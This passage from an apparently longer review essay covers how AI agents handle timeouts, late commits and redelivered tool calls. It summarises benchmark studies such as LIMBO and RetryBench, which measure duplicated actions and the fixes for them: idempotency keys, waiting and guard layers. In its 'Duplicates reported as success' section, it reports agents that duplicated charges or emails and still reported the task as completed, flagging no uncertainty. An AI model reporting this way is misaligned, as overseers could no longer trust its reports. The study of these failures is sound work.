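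A wrong answer is harder to deal with than a changing one because it may look like a normal result. Type checks catch only some errors. In one of Mars and colleagues' examples, a program creates a record for Einstein and a model fills in the date of birth. If the model gave the wrong year, the record would still be valid. Jaseci never retries a function that returns plain text, "since any string is a valid result", so if a model asked to translate a sentence returned an apology instead, Jaseci would accept it.

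Better type checking may make the remaining errors harder to notice. On 300 school mathematics questions, DSPy's failures with OpenAI's models were often replies that would not convert to a number, which a program can detect. Mars and colleagues' system achieved similar accuracy with the newest of these models and mostly avoided such failures, so more of its remaining errors were probably wrong numbers. Hand-written code can also hide errors. In Mars and colleagues' example of the usual approach, the programmer asks the model how confident it is, and the code substitutes 50% if it can't read the answer.

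Old systems could return wrong results too, as the faulty gateway at MIT showed. The remedy was to have the application check the data itself, and the same advice applies to models where a check exists. If the prime-checking agent replies that 91 is prime, a program can divide by 7 and find the mistake. But the shop used a model for `is_duplicate` because nobody had a simple rule for recognising a duplicate order, so it has no such rule for checking the model's answer either. It could ask the customer before charging for a second similar order, though this would cause some annoyance.

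### Where the comparison with RPC breaks down

The RPC critics objected to hiding the network between a caller and a procedure. The network is a fairly small part of what a call to `is_duplicate` hides. A model on the same machine would still be slow and could still be wrong, so marking the function as "remote" would not warn callers of the main risks.

A programmer can rename an RPC procedure everywhere without changing how the program behaves, but renaming a function in meaning-typed programming can change its results. The function has no logic of its own, and its name is part of the prompt. If a programmer renames `is_duplicate` to `is_suspicious`, the model may start to flag unusually large orders.

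Unlike an RPC stub, a model that makes calls can read an error message, look for evidence and decide to ask a person. Once it has put its calls into a program, however, the program runs as written, and the model can use its judgement only before and after the run.

The designers have good reasons for keeping these calls uniform. Mars and colleagues wanted to free programmers from writing prompts and interpreting replies. LangChain wanted the same code to work in testing and production. Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than they make tool calls, because they have trained on millions of real programs but only on artificial examples of tool calls. They also value MCP's uniformity because it lets an agent use a server whose developers have never heard of that agent. It also lets the harness hide access keys from the model, which seems well worth doing.

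Kenton Varda has also answered RPC's critics. Writing as kentonv (2013), he said that hiding latency behind what looks like a normal function call "only makes the problem worse". In Cloudflare's *Cap'n Web* (2025), he argued that RPC's bad reputation was out of date. Early calls blocked the program while it waited, but a modern call returns a promise, reports a network failure as an exception and can share a single round trip with other calls. He added that function calls suit the way programmers already think.

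This is a good answer on latency but only a partial one on failure. An exception makes a failed call hard to miss, but it doesn't show whether the email went out, and a wrong answer raises no exception. Designers could make more of these problems visible while keeping calls that look ordinary. Jaseci lets a function return one of several named values, so `is_duplicate` could return "duplicate", "separate" or "unsure", and the shop could send the unsure cases to a person. That would help only when the model returns "unsure" for cases it is likely to get wrong, and the shop would have to test how often it does.

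## The LIMBO experiments on duplicated actions

The shop can measure how often `is_duplicate` is wrong only if it knows which orders were duplicates. Similarly, testing how agents handle lost replies requires a reliable record of what happened at the other end. In September 2026, Li, who proved that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates after late commits, built a test environment called LIMBO that keeps such a record. It simulates six services and logs every effect in a ledger, so a second charge shows up even if the agent later refunds it. Li ran agents through 25,930 episodes, each one attempt at one task.

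### Twelve tasks and twelve faults

The six services handle billing, social media posts, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Twelve task templates combine them. In one, the agent charges two or three customers and sends an email. In another, it announces a software release with posts on two platforms, a ticket and an email. The longest requires about ten separate changes. Every instruction ends with a request to perform each action exactly once.

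In most episodes, LIMBO makes one chosen call go wrong. Four of the twelve faults, such as an outage or a message that the agent has sent too many requests, clearly show that the action failed. The other eight are harder to interpret.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What happens on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | A timeout | Nothing |
| Lost acknowledgement | A timeout | The action takes effect immediately |
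| Late commit, fixed delay | A timeout | The action takes effect after 90 seconds |
| Late commit, varying delay | A timeout | The action takes effect after 40 seconds to two hours |
| True server error | HTTP 500, a general error code | Nothing |
| Misleading server error | HTTP 500 | The action takes effect |
| Partial batch | An error | Some database rows go in and the rest do not |
| Redelivery | A normal success message | The service receives the request twice |

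The agent can make up to 40 tool calls. One tool lets it wait on a simulated clock, and another lets it ask a human operator for help. At the end it must report the task as completed, partial or failed, and list any operations whose outcome it is unsure of.

Li tested nine models from five companies and treated six of them as frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, ran the same episodes. The much older GPT-4.1 also ran them, but it completed only 87%, and Li left it out of the pooled figures.

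Every model faced the same faults on the same tasks, which makes the comparisons between models fair. Li also checked that the responses didn't reveal whether a timed-out action had taken effect. When two episodes differed only in that respect, the agent's next step was the same in 87% of pairs. Two runs of the same episode agreed slightly less often, in 82% of pairs, so the agents evidently couldn't tell whether the action had taken effect.

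### What the models did

When told to act exactly once, the frontier models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement. They almost always checked first, found that the action had gone through, and did not repeat it. Duplicating the action is the textbook mistake that critics of RPC expected from programmers.

They did somewhat worse when a server carried out the request but reported an error, duplicating the action in 8% of episodes. The two weaker models duplicated 18% of actions whose acknowledgement was lost and 47% of actions that ended in a misleading server error. In one recorded run, GPT-5.4 mini emailed an announcement, received the error code, and sent the email again without checking the Sent folder. It then reported success, although the recipients had received the announcement twice.

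For late commits, the frontier models' rate was 56%, and for redeliveries it was 74%.

| Model | Duplicates when a prompt check would settle the matter (%) | Duplicates after late commits (%) | Duplicates after redelivery (%) | Exactly-once success over all faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 | 79 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 | 72 |
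| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 | 69 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 51 |

The first column of results combines lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and partial batches.

The redelivery column is nearly constant because, in about three quarters of the operations that LIMBO disrupts, the service carries out the second copy whatever the model does, and the model gets a success message. In the rest, the action is idempotent or the service accepts an idempotency key. The 74% therefore reflects Li's choice of services rather than how careful the agents were.

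The same quarter of operations lowers the overall duplication rate for late commits, which is 56%. Where the agent had no key to use and the action was not idempotent, the rate works out to roughly three duplicates in every four late commits.

### An announcement that appeared twice

In one of Li's recorded runs, Claude Opus 5.5 announced a software release. The service lost no data, and the agent checked its work twice.

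1. The agent posts the announcement to LinkedIn, and the call times out.
2. It posts to Weibo, which works.
3. It lists the five latest posts on LinkedIn. In LIMBO this list is always up to date, and the announcement isn't on it.
4. It posts to LinkedIn again and gets a success message.
5. It lists the LinkedIn posts once more.
6. It creates the ticket, sends the email and reports the task as completed.

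The first LinkedIn request was still on its way at step 3. It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the announcement then appeared twice. A careful human with the same tools could easily have posted it twice too.

GPT-6 Astra got the same task with the same fault. It too posted to Weibo and then looked for the announcement on LinkedIn, but it asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once. In general, only 1% of the 84 late-commit episodes in which the agent never repeated the call ended with a duplicate. When an agent repeated the call within a minute of the timeout, 69% of 297 episodes ended with a duplicate.

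All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the call produced duplicates, but this doesn't show that waiting longer was worse. Nearly all of them were using services whose lists lag, and they counted the lag from the timeout instead of from when the original action took effect. Suppose an email call times out after 30 seconds and the Sent folder runs two minutes behind. The agent waits two minutes, checks the folder at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again. But the original goes out at 90 seconds and doesn't appear in the folder until 210 seconds.

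The 100% figure covers only agents that waited and then repeated the call. An agent that waited, found the email and stopped would count among those that never repeated it. The result therefore means that an agent gets no benefit from waiting by the wrong clock, not that waiting is useless.

### How much depends on the model, the harness and the contract

Li wanted to know which of these factors best predicts a duplicate. Li used a statistical model to predict whether a duplicate would occur in each episode, then measured how much the prediction improved when one more factor was added, such as which AI model was running. Because the improvement depends on which factors are already included, Li averaged it over every possible order of adding them. This gives each factor's share of the explained variation, called its Shapley share.

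| Factor | All faults together (%) | A prompt check settles the matter (%) | A prompt check cannot settle it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool contract | 36 | 30 | 81 |
| Type of fault | 56 | 18 | 10 |
| AI model | 9 | 53 | 8 |

The last column combines late commits and redeliveries. Rounding takes some columns slightly past 100.

Li argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the model for the first group of faults and on the contract for the second. The first half of this seems right, because these duplicates occur only when a model doesn't check. However, the 53% share depends on the mix of models. It fell to 39% in a later experiment with only frontier models, which resemble one another.

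The second half is too strong, because the choice of model clearly matters too. Including redelivery lowers the model's share, since redelivery leaves the model nothing to decide. For late commits alone, the rate ranges from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7, a gap too wide to be chance. The contract still limits what any model can achieve, since an agent without a key can avoid a duplicate only by leaving the task open or getting help.

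To test the harness's effect, Li ran the same tasks in three products that developers use: GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and an agent called Hermes. Each kept its own prompts, memory management and retry rules, and reached the simulated services through an MCP server. Their duplicate rates were 27%, 30% and 29%, compared with 26% for Li's own minimal harness. The harness accounted for 3% of the explained variation for the first group of faults and none for the second. Before the study, Li had predicted at least 10%.

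These three harnesses evidently didn't resend failed calls to Li's server in any way that changed the results. A harness that does so behaves very differently, so these results don't show that harnesses in general are harmless.

### Retries that the model never saw

In another experiment, Li put a layer of software between the model and its tools. This layer repeated any call that ended in a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests, up to three times and with growing pauses. The model received only the final result. The table shows how often the four models tested completed the task with every effect happening exactly once.

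| Model | No added layer (%) | Hidden retries after clear refusals only (%) | Hidden retries after timeouts and server errors too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79 | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 | 77 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 74 | 51 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59 | 59 | 48 |

On average, success fell from 72% to 50%, and duplicates occurred in half of all episodes. When an acknowledgement was lost, the action was duplicated before the model received anything, so the stronger models' good habits made almost no difference. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 20 points to three.

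The retries in the middle column were just as invisible to the model, but they followed only errors that meant the service had refused the request, and they did no damage. So hiding a retry isn't harmful in itself. The damage came from software that repeated calls without checking when their outcome was unknown. The model would usually have checked if the decision had been left to it.

The problem showed up only in the count of effects. An ordinary test might even have scored the harmful version higher, because agents using it finished the required work in practically every episode, averaged 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7, and took less than half the simulated time.

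Li describes these retries as typical of common client software, which is broadly fair. AWS says that every client in one of its software kits automatically retries errors that are likely to be temporary, including timeouts while waiting for a response. LangChain has a similar retry component for tool calls, but developers have to add it themselves. Some real clients are safer than Li's, however. Stripe's clients can generate a key and send it with each automatic retry, and they follow a server header that indicates whether to retry. Li's layer had neither feature, so the drop to 50% is best read as the effect of retrying without such safeguards, and well-designed retries would do better.

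### What happened when Li changed what the model was told

The closest LIMBO comes to testing the old claim about programmers is a set of experiments that changed only the text the model received.

In the first, Li removed every statement about delays and consistency from the tool descriptions, including the note that a message can take up to two minutes to appear in a search of sent mail. The share of episodes with duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Without the note about the delay, an agent that searches for an email ten seconds after a timeout and finds nothing has little reason to distrust the result.

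Li also added an explicit warning to every unsafe tool that the action was not idempotent, but the rate was 24%, practically the same as without the warning. The models apparently already knew that sending an email twice produces two emails. They couldn't know how far behind a particular Sent folder runs unless somebody told them.

These comparisons use 216 matched episodes from twelve tasks. The rise to 34% amounts to about 26 more episodes with duplicates, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, the contrast is useful for anyone who writes tool descriptions, because a fact about this service helped and a general caution did not.

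General advice did help one model. Li added a few rules to the prompt, including that a timeout doesn't mean the action failed and that the agent should check before repeating anything that creates, sends, charges or deploys. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's exactly-once success rate rose from 59% to 67%. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained three points, and the two strongest models gained nothing. A simpler prompt that only asked the model to think about why a call had failed helped none of them.

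The wording of the task also affected how often models duplicated actions. When Li removed the closing request that each action happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check would settle, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. The rate barely changed for redeliveries. Most of the increase for faults that an immediate check would settle came from weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the rate for frontier models rose from 4% to 7%.

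People who ask an assistant to email a supplier rarely add "exactly once". The results for all nine models therefore probably understate agents' error rates in everyday use, especially for the weaker models. A single sentence with no new information about networks or services nearly halved the weaker models' error rate, which suggests that some of their errors are closer to forgetting than to ignorance. Waldo and colleagues believed that a visible reminder would have this effect on programmers but never tested it.

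None of these experiments varied whether a call looked local or remote. The prompt told every agent that its tools acted on live production systems, and a timeout is a fairly strong hint that a call is remote. LIMBO therefore measures the effect of hiding a service's delays and a harness's retries, but does not measure the effect of hiding the network itself.

### Keys on every write

In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent action accept an idempotency key: charges and posts on Mastodon, one of the social platforms. Frontier models attached a key to these calls in 98% of the relevant episodes without being told to, and the weaker models did so in 85%. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 made the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon" from the product, version and platform, which is sensible because the model can easily write the same key again.

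Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent action accepted a key, and mentioned the new option in each tool's description. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Duplicates under the standard contracts (%) | Duplicates with keys available everywhere (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9 | 4 |
| Misleading server error | 21 | 6 |
| Late commit | 61 | 9 |
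| Partial batch | 25 | 0 |
| Redelivery | 74 | 7 |

These rates combine the four models from the retry experiment, including a weak one, so the rate in the first row is higher than the frontier models' 0.5%.

No other change that Li tried worked nearly as well, and this one worked in every harness. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it cut duplicates from 35–37% to zero in all four.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys incorrectly. Across the experiments where keys were available everywhere, agents repeated a late-committing call 490 times. In 432 cases they reused the original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced duplicates. In the other two cases the agent made a new key for the retry, and both produced duplicates.

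The zero in 432 is expected, because Li's simulated services always honour a key. The agent reused a key in 88% of repeats, which is more informative. That rate is high enough to make keys worth offering, but too low to rely on the model alone to reuse them. Li recommends that the harness fix one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies later.

### The price of waiting

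Li also measured how well waiting works for a caller without a key. The harness held each repeated call until a set time plus the service's documented lag had passed since the original request, then checked before letting the call through.

When every late request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait raised exactly-once success from 39% to 99% and lengthened the average episode from 2.9 to 3.8 simulated minutes. A one-minute wait raised success only to 43%.

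The results were much poorer when the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Exactly-once success (%) | Average length of an episode (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No added waiting | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait 5 minutes | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | 71 | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | 84 | 49.9 |
| Perfect knowledge of when each request will arrive | 99 | 19.5 |
| Keys available everywhere | 92 | 0.9 |

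The fifth row is a hypothetical ideal, since no real harness has that knowledge. Even this ideal takes almost 20 minutes per episode, while keys did nearly as well in under a minute.

Li argues that tool developers should publish how late a request can still take effect and how long their lists take to update. This seems like less work than adding keys to an old system.

### A guard that reassured the model

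Li also built a protective layer called the guard in under 200 lines of code. When the model repeats a call whose outcome is unknown, the guard checks whether the first attempt took effect, and checks again after the service's documented lag, before letting the repeat through. It attaches keys where a service accepts them. If a repeat is unsafe and the guard cannot check, it blocks the call and tells the model to ask the operator. It also adds a note to the failed call that its outcome is unknown.

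The guard raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's exactly-once success rate from 59% to 76%, about level with the frontier models. It made no difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which already checked without it.

GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse with the guard. After late commits, it duplicated the action in 71% of episodes, up from 50% without the guard. It asked the operator for help in only 3% of these episodes, down from 12%, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%. Li attributes this to the guard's note that it would check before allowing an identical retry. The model apparently relied on that check, which, like the model's own, cannot detect a request still in transit.

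This explanation is plausible, and people also take more risks when they trust a safety device. But Li hasn't tested it properly. In a separate experiment, duplicates occurred in 36% of episodes with or without the note. That experiment used only the two models that the guard had helped most, which did not include GPT-6 Sol. Running GPT-6 Sol with the guard but without the note would settle the question fairly cheaply.

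A simpler layer, modelled on the wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues, only checked before repeating an identical call. It changed the three frontier models' results by at most a point and improved the weaker model's by three points. This kind of check adds very little when the model already checks for itself.

### When agents could not check

Li finds an odd result when sorting the frontier models' duplicated actions by the kind of check available. The faults here are lost acknowledgements, misleading errors, late commits and partial batches.

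| What the service offers | Duplicates (%) |
|---|---|
| The action is idempotent | 0 |
| It accepts a key | 1.5 |
| No key, but an up-to-date list | 28 |
| No key, and a list that lags | 31 |
| No key and no list | 13 |

Agents did better with no list to consult than with an unreliable one. Without a list, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes, but when they had one they nearly always used it and tended to believe it if it showed nothing.

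Li concludes that a read-back that cannot show delayed effects is worse than none. That was true for these agents in this setting, but the result depends heavily on the operator, who always answers truthfully and in effect knows what happened to the request. A real operator who opened LinkedIn 20 seconds after the timeout in the earlier example would also have found no announcement, and might well have told the agent to post again. The category with no list also contains only one kind of action, posting on X.

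Services should also keep their lists despite this finding, because an up-to-date list prevents the most common mistake. After a lost acknowledgement, agents that checked an up-to-date list before repeating the call duplicated it in 0.8% of cases, compared with 13.4% when the list lagged. Problems arise when an agent treats an empty list as proof that no request is still on its way. A line in the tool's response such as "requests from the last two minutes may be missing" might help.

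Agents showed no sign of being more careful when an action could not be undone. They repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Duplicates reported as success

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes ended with at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, so someone reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

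Much of this probably isn't dishonesty. By the rates in Li's results, redeliveries account for nearly half of these episodes, and in a redelivery the agent receives only a success message, so it naturally reports "completed". But even if all of those agents reported success, about 80% of the others did too, and most of the others had received a timeout or an error. Those that had could reasonably have listed the operation as uncertain, and the form they filled in at the end had a place for it.

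The shop therefore cannot find double charges by reading its agent's reports. It has to compare the payment company's records with its own orders.

### How far the results reach

LIMBO measures what agents do after a particular fault. Li chose which faults would occur and how often, so the overall rates, such as 28% under the standard contracts, do not carry over directly to real use. If one call in 10,000 ended in a late commit, an agent that duplicated 56% of these would cause one such duplicate in about 18,000 calls. A busy company would notice this, though a small shop might never encounter it. LIMBO does not show whether one in 10,000 is realistic.

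The services are also simulated, but Li modelled them on documented practice. Billing, for example, follows Stripe's rules for keys. Li chose the delays and the split between actions with and without keys. Li thinks that, if anything, many real services do worse than two in eleven.

The thousands of episodes also come from only twelve templates. Episodes from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent episodes would. Li allows for this with wide intervals, such as 51% to 82% for Claude Opus 5.5 after late commits. Two methods of estimating how much a lagging or missing list raises the odds of a duplicate both showed an increase, but of quite different sizes, 6.4 times and 2.9 times.

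Li registered six predictions before the main experiment and, to Li's credit, makes the failures as easy to find as the successes. Three predictions held up: lagging or missing lists lead to more duplicates than the safer contracts, a check on a lagging list is less reliable than one on an up-to-date list, and agents often report duplicated work as completed. The prediction about the contract, the model and the harness held only in part, and the one about irreversible actions was inconclusive. The prediction that the guard alone would cut duplicates to 2% in every harness failed badly, with rates of 28% and 29%.

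Several of the most interesting results came later and are exploratory, including the separate shares for the two groups of faults, the services with keys everywhere, the waiting experiments and the removal of the "exactly once" sentence. The effect of keys is so large, and follows so directly from how keys work, that its exploratory status hardly matters. The shares need more caution, because Li divided the faults into groups after the plan was fixed, and the pooled analysis planned in advance gives the model a share of only 9%.

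LIMBO's scoring also has a gap. Liu and colleagues point out that it is based on how an episode ends, whereas their own test checks whether a retry was justified when the agent chose it. An agent that blindly repeats a request therefore counts as a success in LIMBO if the original request was lost.

Unplanned failures may look different. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in which an agent's own code had crashed after making some of its changes. They estimate that the agent's next steps did lasting harm in about a quarter of such cases. A third of the harmful recoveries they found involved deleted data or a wrong order rather than a duplicate, so no idempotency key would have prevented them. In their small pilot, one modest model kept creating new identifiers for work it had already done. Li's agents reused their keys far more reliably, perhaps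 because they were stronger models, or because they were repeating a single call rather than rewriting a whole program.

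## Other experiments on ambiguous tool results

A LIMBO agent could check, wait, ask the operator and try again, so the outcome of an episode reflects a series of choices. RetryBench, which Liu and colleagues built around their rule for a single retry, tests only one of those choices. It consists of 1,728 single decisions by OpenAI models, and its results depend surprisingly heavily on wording.

### A misleading name for a key

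Each RetryBench prompt describes a task, such as opening an issue in a software project or publishing a release, for which the call has timed out and a lookup has found nothing. In the first study, the prompt explains that the lookup may be out of date and that the first attempt may still take effect. It gives the original idempotency key, key-A, and states that the service ignores repeats with the same key but not those with a different one. The model can retry with a key, retry without one, wait, leave the matter unresolved, or stop and call the task complete.

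Retrying with key-A is safe whatever happened to the first attempt, so the decision should be easy. Liu and colleagues then added a line about a second key that gives no protection. The table shows what GPT-5.6 Luna did in 40 decisions per row. Liu and colleagues swapped the names of the two keys in half of those decisions.

| Line added to the prompt | Reused the valid key | Retried with the wrong key | Left it unresolved |
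|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key: key-B." | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string: key-B." | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation): key-B." | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three new phrasings of each kind. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the other key a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the wording was neutral. Results also differed between phrases that mean nearly the same thing. Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the other key as "not suggested for use", and in 25 of 40 when it described the mention of that key as "not an endorsement".

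The prompt contained all the facts Luna needed, but a label led it to choose the wrong key. This error differs from the one that critics of RPC described, because Luna had the relevant facts. If the harness set the key, as Li recommends, the model would not have to choose one.

Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the valid key in every decision in the first round of wording tests, so the test can't show whether a harder version would have misled them. Liu and colleagues also turned reasoning off and limited each answer to 256 tokens, which may have hurt Luna's performance. They chose the phrases and the four tasks themselves, so the rate of 27 in 120 doesn't estimate how often agents pick the wrong key in real use.

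### Justified retries and lucky ones

Liu and colleagues replayed every decision in the three situations their retry rule has to cover: the first attempt had failed permanently, was still running, or had succeeded but did not yet appear in the lookup. Luna's 40 decisions with the "candidate recovery key" therefore led to 120 outcomes.

| Luna's choice | Decisions | Outcomes with exactly one effect | Outcomes with a duplicate | Outcomes with no effect |
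|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the valid key | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Retry with the wrong key | 11 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Leave it unresolved | 19 | 38 | 0 | 19 |

A scorer that only counted effects would pass 79 of the 120 outcomes (66%), although Luna made the safe choice in 25% of its decisions. If the scorer also required the agent to finish the task, 41 outcomes would pass, including 11 lucky retries with the wrong key.

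Counting only duplicates has the opposite fault, because it misses differences in how often the task was safely finished. Luna caused no duplicates with either wording, but it safely finished the task 39 times with the "alternative" wording and 22 times with the "unrelated" wording.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, found a similar gap in the software that runs an agent's actions. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses, without a live model, while crashing the software at chosen moments. The complete version repeated no effects in 200 trials, while each of three simpler versions repeated effects in 117. Xu then switched off the step that queries the service after a crash to find out what happened. The software still repeated no effects, but in all 100 trials where the action had gone through before the crash, its outcome remained unclear. A shop in that position would not charge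 anyone twice, but it wouldn't know which orders to send out.

### The order of the options

RetryBench's second study offered no key. The prompt either labelled the evidence "weak", without explaining the term, or left the label out. Liu and colleagues listed the four possible actions in all 24 orders and compared how often two models chose to retry.

| Model | Label | Retried when "retry" came first (%) | Retried when it came later (%) |
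|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | "Weak" | 79 | 97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 81 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | "Weak" | 56 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 58 | 85 |

The order of a list contains no information about the service, so testing a model with only one order could give a result that is off by about 20 percentage points. Most of the difference came from two tasks. Without the label, GPT-5.4 retried a review comment in one of 12 decisions when "retry" was listed first and in 24 of 36 when it was not, but it always retried a release.

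Liu and colleagues don't call these retries mistakes, because the prompt didn't cover what the lookup could miss. Still, the two models retried in 84% of the 768 decisions with no proof that the first attempt had failed. This fits Li's finding that agents duplicated actions more often when the tool descriptions left out delays. A "not found" result alone seems to be enough to make many models retry.

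### The same timeout with and without an effect

LIMBO and RetryBench build on a design that Sun introduced in *Did It Happen?* (2026), a test with 81 software engineering templates. The agent gets the same timeout in two versions of a task, one where the action has taken effect and one where it has not.

Pairing the versions reveals which agents retry, or don't, out of habit. An agent that always retries does well when the action failed but creates a duplicate when it succeeded. One that never retries avoids the duplicate but leaves the action undone when it failed. To get both versions right, an agent has to find out what happened or use a key that makes the retry safe.

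Li reports that the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun also tried putting advice in the prompt, but that alone evidently did not solve the problem.

Sun's figure of one half is far higher than the 0.5% of episodes in which LIMBO's frontier models duplicated an action after a lost acknowledgement. The two figures measure different things, since a blind retry causes a duplicate only if the first attempt succeeded. LIMBO's agents also had instructions to act exactly once, and nearly always had a list to check or an operator to ask. Sun's result is probably better evidence of what models do when they can't easily find out whether the first attempt succeeded.

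Sun left out partial commits and lists that are slow to update. A status query can therefore immediately reveal whether a request succeeded, and the results don't show whether the same models would wait for a request still in transit.

### When a fixed rule does the retrying

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. It measured recovery only on tasks the agent had completed in the normal run, so that general weakness would not count as a failure to recover. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks normally. After a lost acknowledgement, they recovered in 47% of the cases they had completed normally. With the simplest recovery method, 53% of all faulted runs produced a duplicate.

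Those retries came from software around the models, which repeated any failed call up to three times, much like the hidden retries in Li's experiment. Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in both UndoBench and LIMBO. Under UndoBench's fixed rule, 66% of its runs had duplicates. In LIMBO, where the model made its own decisions, the figure was 14% for faults that an immediate check would resolve. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but UndoBench's figure clearly reflects the retry loop more than Gemini's own decisions.

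UndoBench is more informative about timing. Sah and colleagues introduced the fault before the service changed anything, partway through the change, or after the change was complete but before the reply arrived. The table gives recovery rates on four tasks for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change (%) | Fault partway through (%) | Fault after the change (%) |
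|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77 | 0 | 43 |
| Retry with a key | 77 | 0 | 46 |
| Check, then retry | 77 | 26 | 75 |

When a call has had no effect yet, a plain retry works as well as any other method. When a job is half-finished, putting a key on each call doesn't help, because the key can prevent a repeat but can't repair the job. Checking what had already been done rescued one of the four tasks. The check found that a new version of a cloud service was already running, so the recovery method skipped the second deployment and let the agent move traffic to the new version. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked every further Git command, and the recovery method had no permitted way to remove it.

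Keys also had little effect in UndoBench's main experiment. Adding them to every call lowered the duplicate rate only from 53% to 45%, because three of the 12 services honoured them. Sah and colleagues then made every service honour keys. With Gemini and GLM, recovery after a lost acknowledgement rose from 33% to 97%, and none of the 960 faulted runs produced a duplicate. Most of the remaining failures were empty or invalid model responses before the first tool call.

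That 97% depends on treating two identical calls within one task as a single action, because UndoBench computes each key from the task and the call's arguments. Trofimov and Novikov examined how well this would work in their recorded runs, most of which involved a shopping application. Keys computed from the arguments would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 episodes, 23 of them harmless, they would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart needed to add the same product again, and the key would have made the second addition look like a repeat.

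### Wrappers and scripts

Mansoor and colleagues tested their wrapper, which checks whether a call took effect before retrying it, with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent set up a customer's account and sent one welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the account task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

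These are large improvements, but the comparison was with an agent instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. LIMBO's stronger agents, which were free to check for themselves, gained almost nothing from a similar wrapper. The experiment therefore shows that checking is better than retrying blindly, which is useful for a harness that currently does so, but not how much the wrapper would help an agent that is already careful.

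With 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method, the smaller differences are also uncertain. Mansoor and colleagues describe the fall in duplicates as significant in every setting, but in their table it meets the usual 5% standard in four of the six.

Mansoor and colleagues also ran a version that checked but never retried. In a separate set of runs on the account task, this version succeeded about 80% of the time and produced duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. They call the two versions comparable, but the result is still a useful warning that retrying after a check adds another chance of error.

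*IdempotencyBench* (Gopnal Swamy, 2026) counts hidden effects under several retry systems. Its reported results come from scripted agents that follow fixed rules, not from a model. According to Li, Gopnal Swamy argues from these results that exactly-once behaviour depends on the system that executes the calls and not on prompting. Scripts are good for testing whether the system matters, because the agent's behaviour stays constant while the system changes, but they can't rule out an effect of prompting, because they don't respond to prompts. LIMBO's "exactly once" instruction did reduce duplicates, so prompting evidently matters too.

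### Benchmarks where a duplicate costs nothing

Many other studies break an agent's tools and measure whether it still finishes the task. *ToolMaze* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes visible failures, such as an error message, and silent ones, such as an old price that looks current. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked and 42% when they failed. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) adds timeouts, request limits, incomplete responses and changes to a tool's format.

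These are reasonable tests of whether an agent can find another way to its goal, but Li points out that neither tracks whether a failed call took effect. ToolMaze groups timeouts with temporary errors that a retry resolves, so an immediate retry counts as correct.

Suppose such a test included the earlier case of the broken printer, where a repeated call created a second ticket. If the scorer checks only whether a ticket for the printer exists, the duplicate doesn't affect the score. An agent that stops because it can't tell whether the first call worked may score worse than one that repeats it without checking.

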